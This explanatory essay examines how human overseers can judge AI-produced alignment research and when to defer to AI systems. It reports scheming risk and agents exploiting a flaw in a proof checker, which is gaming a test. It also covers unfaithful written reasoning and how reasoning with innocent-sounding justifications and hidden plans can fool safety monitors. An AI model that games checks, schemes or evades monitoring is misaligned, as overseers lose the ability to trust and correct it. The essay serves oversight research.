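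If an overseer initially thinks the agent is as likely to be scheming as not, ten favourable, independent studies should make her practically certain that it is safe. If the studies share the assumption, she should still put the chance of scheming at nearly 5 per cent, provided such studies always clear a safe agent. A hundred more studies that relied on the assumption would hardly change this. One favourable study that did not rely on it, with the same 10 per cent chance of misleading, would reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.5 per cent.

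In a similar example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent writes ten papers that all assume the persona selection model, a theory of how AI systems behave. Human experts who share a method can also rely on the same assumption, but AI agents may share their training data as well and even be copies of one another. Human reviewers add their own biases.

A shared mistake can spread quickly among AI agents. Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on mathematics problems. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked their proofs, and the others learned of it through a shared library. The program then accepted one supposed solution after another, all relying on the same flaw. Counting these as separate successes would have been badly misleading. But although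 all the agents ran on the same model, some refused to use the flaw and reported the ones that did, so copies of a model do not always fail together.

An overseer needs no training to ask what single mistake would make all the studies wrong, or to see why the question matters, but getting a complete answer is much harder. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of studies can depend on each other even when no two of them do. An example is three facts about two coin tosses: whether the first coin landed heads, whether the second did, and whether they matched. Knowing one tells you nothing about either of the others, but knowing two tells you the third. Dependence can also appear suddenly. If a new agent learns to interfere with its own training, every study that had ruled this out becomes wrong at the same time.

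The overseer could ask an agent to pick the few studies that matter most, so that she has fewer connections to consider. She would then have to trust the agent's choice.

### Arguments that no human can evaluate

Bowkis and colleagues also expect that the case for a very advanced system's safety may depend on concepts that humans do not have, or on patterns that an agent has learned from more data than anyone could read. A reviewer cannot find the mistake in a step if she does not understand what the step means. A committee of physicists could vouch for an argument they did not fully understand because it had been formally proved, but a formal proof requires a formal statement of the conclusion, and nobody has one for "this system is not scheming".

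Humans would then have to rely on how the agents were trained. A developer might train agents on tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over to the rest. For example, it might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that the agent also becomes good at designing experiments that reveal dishonesty. But if the existing tests do not measure honesty, an agent that predicts their results perfectly has learned nothing useful about honesty. Another approach is to split a hard question into easier ones, as in debate. Bowkis and colleagues object that debate was designed for arguments whose parts together imply the conclusion, and that nobody has a good method for combining many probabilities that depend on each other.

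People routinely assume that skill carries over from tested tasks to untested ones. A hospital, for example, lets a newly qualified surgeon handle emergencies that no examination covered. But hospitals have long experience of how people who pass these examinations perform, and there is no comparable experience with AI systems that do alignment research.

### Starting with research that people can check

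Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful, because he thinks people can judge much of alignment research quite well. In ordinary empirical science, researchers often disagree about what an experiment means, but they can test the predictions of each interpretation with further experiments. Mathematicians can check proofs. He contrasts these fields with conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, where people think and argue but never get to see the answer. He thinks humans have a fairly strong record in empirical science but a fairly weak one in conceptual research.

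Carlsmith therefore wants to automate empirical alignment research first, then use a huge amount of it to improve the methods for judging conceptual alignment research. AI systems could run large numbers of experiments on debate and similar methods, study what goes on inside models, and investigate how well behaviour on checkable tasks predicts behaviour elsewhere. He aims for systems that do all kinds of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Humans could still supervise such systems. He treats "hand-off", when humans no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good, as a separate step.

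Carlsmith also distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it, which is close to the distinction between first-order and second-order reasons. You can assess whether a textbook on string theory is accurate by checking what it says or by asking who wrote it and how. Researchers usually have good evidence that their human colleagues were trying to get things right. They have less such evidence about AI systems, so they have to check the work more thoroughly. If their checks are good enough, they might even use systems that could be scheming, though Carlsmith finds that prospect frightening and would want it to be temporary.

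Carlsmith's plan asks overseers to accept these premises:

- Scientists can usually tell good empirical research from bad.
- Experiments in alignment are enough like other experiments for that record to apply.
- Methods that work on research people can check will also work on research they cannot.
- Humans can combine the results into a sound safety assessment.

Most people already believe the first, since they can see that medicines and aircraft work. The second is plausible for many experiments on present models, although Bowkis and colleagues point out that even automated testing involves many small judgements about what to look for and how to present the results. The third needs evidence that nobody has yet. Carlsmith concedes that the fourth is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine very different kinds of evidence. He is cautiously optimistic that humans could do most of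 this work for the first systems that match top human experts. The example of the ten studies suggests that humans are most likely to go wrong here, and they could not test their conclusion before acting on it.

### What people would need to know before deferring

Ryan Greenblatt's February 2026 essay for Redwood Research, *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, considers what would have to be true before people fully deferred to AI systems. By this he means letting them do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, manage other dangers and make the strategic decisions. The systems' judgement would then replace that of their overseers on nearly every question, which is a far wider form of pre-emption than when a doctor accepts a mark on a scan.

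Greenblatt thinks AI systems would have to meet several conditions before people hand safety work over to them. They must not be scheming, and they must let humans correct them or shut them down. They must faithfully pursue what people want on huge, messy tasks that nobody can check. They need good judgement on subjects where people seldom find out who was right. And they must stay this way while doing the equivalent of years or decades of human work. As a rough standard, he suggests that things should go as well as if a group of fairly virtuous human safety researchers were doing the work.

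At the start, the systems would only have to be good enough to make their successors better still, a condition Greenblatt calls the "Basin of Good Deference". He is fairly confident that something like it exists but says it is unclear how hard it would be to reach. He guesses that systems with a good start and about a month's lead over outside dangers would have a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks. An overseer should not take much comfort from that figure, because she cannot tell whether the systems have had a good start.

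Greenblatt would test how systems behave, but only after ruling out whatever could make the tests misleading. A scheming system might behave well to pass. Somebody might also have tampered with a system's training data, or the system might act differently because it can tell that it is being tested. Good behaviour in a test therefore cannot be the main reason to believe that a system is not scheming. The essay largely assumes that humans will have some other reason. The tests would also have to predict behaviour in what Greenblatt calls "a regime we can't afford to run even once", with thousands of agents working for months. He expects the tests to help researchers improve their systems, but not to provide a high level of assurance.

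He doesn't recommend full deference as a good plan in itself. He thinks that rushing it would be very dangerous and that having more time would be much better, but that it may be the best choice left if there is no time. So someone could accept all his conditions and still reject the plan because she believes governments can slow AI development down.

Under partial deference, people hand over some tasks and keep others, for example by leaving research to AI systems while humans decide on strategy. This requires them to accept less than full deference does, because for each task they hand over, they need to believe only that the system does it well and that their remaining controls would limit the harm if it did not. An overseer could support these beliefs with records from similar tasks whose results people could check. But if the humans who decide whether to build the next agent rely on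 an AI system's summary of the evidence, they have handed over part of that decision too. Greenblatt expects human work to become too slow to compete, so he sees partial deference as a stage on the way to full deference.

### Whether a system's written reasoning can serve as a premise

Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer may hope to rely on it. If she cannot check the argument itself, the text can still be evidence about the system, but only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the system actually reached its answer.

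The reasoning that a model writes out often does not reflect how it reached its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment from April 2025 in which researchers at Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39 per cent. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava have since argued that a hint can shape the written steps without being explicitly mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Researchers therefore disagree about how unfaithful the reasoning is, and a layperson has no easy way to tell who is right.

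Reading an AI system's reasoning can also mislead a checker. In a simulation that Exame describes, AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra to look for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's actions. It missed 19 per cent of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it could also read the full reasoning. OpenAI has not said how many records were checked or why the checker did worse, and in other researchers' tests the reasoning helped. A plausible explanation is that the reasoning included innocent-sounding justifications for actions that the checker would otherwise have flagged.

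A confession in a system's reasoning is much stronger evidence than the absence of one. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is sabotaging its research, and that a saboteur would reveal its plan in its reasoning 60 per cent of the time. If she finds nothing suspicious, she should lower her estimate to about 4 per cent. If a saboteur would reveal its plan only 20 per cent of the time, she should lower it only to about 8 per cent. To use clean reasoning as a premise, she needs to know roughly how often a saboteur would reveal its plan, and the way a developer trains the system could change that rate.

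Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model might stop mentioning shortcuts without taking fewer of them, and an overseer who read only the reasoning would think it had improved. Google says in its safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, that it avoids training models directly against its monitors so that it can still monitor their reasoning. But leaving the reasoning ungraded may not be enough. Baum argues that rewarding results alone can favour motivated reasoning, because a model that reasons its way into ignoring a rule may receive more reward than one that follows it.

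Written reasoning is also becoming less informative as models improve. In March 2026, Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reported that thirteen models could barely change how they wrote their reasoning when told to. By December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) was warning that newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their steps and are better at leaving things out on request. In the technical report behind that warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they had expected.

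These findings do not show that models are hiding their plans. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AISI tests, notes that researchers had told the models to leave things out, and that the models still struggled to keep this up over very long stretches of reasoning. The Russian business magazine Инк reports a similar caution from OpenAI researchers, who found in some tests that models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

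An overseer could still give some weight to reasoning that shows no sign of a violation if the developer regularly planted violations and published how often the reasoning revealed them. She would also need to know whether the developer had penalised models for what they wrote, which she can ask without understanding how the models work.
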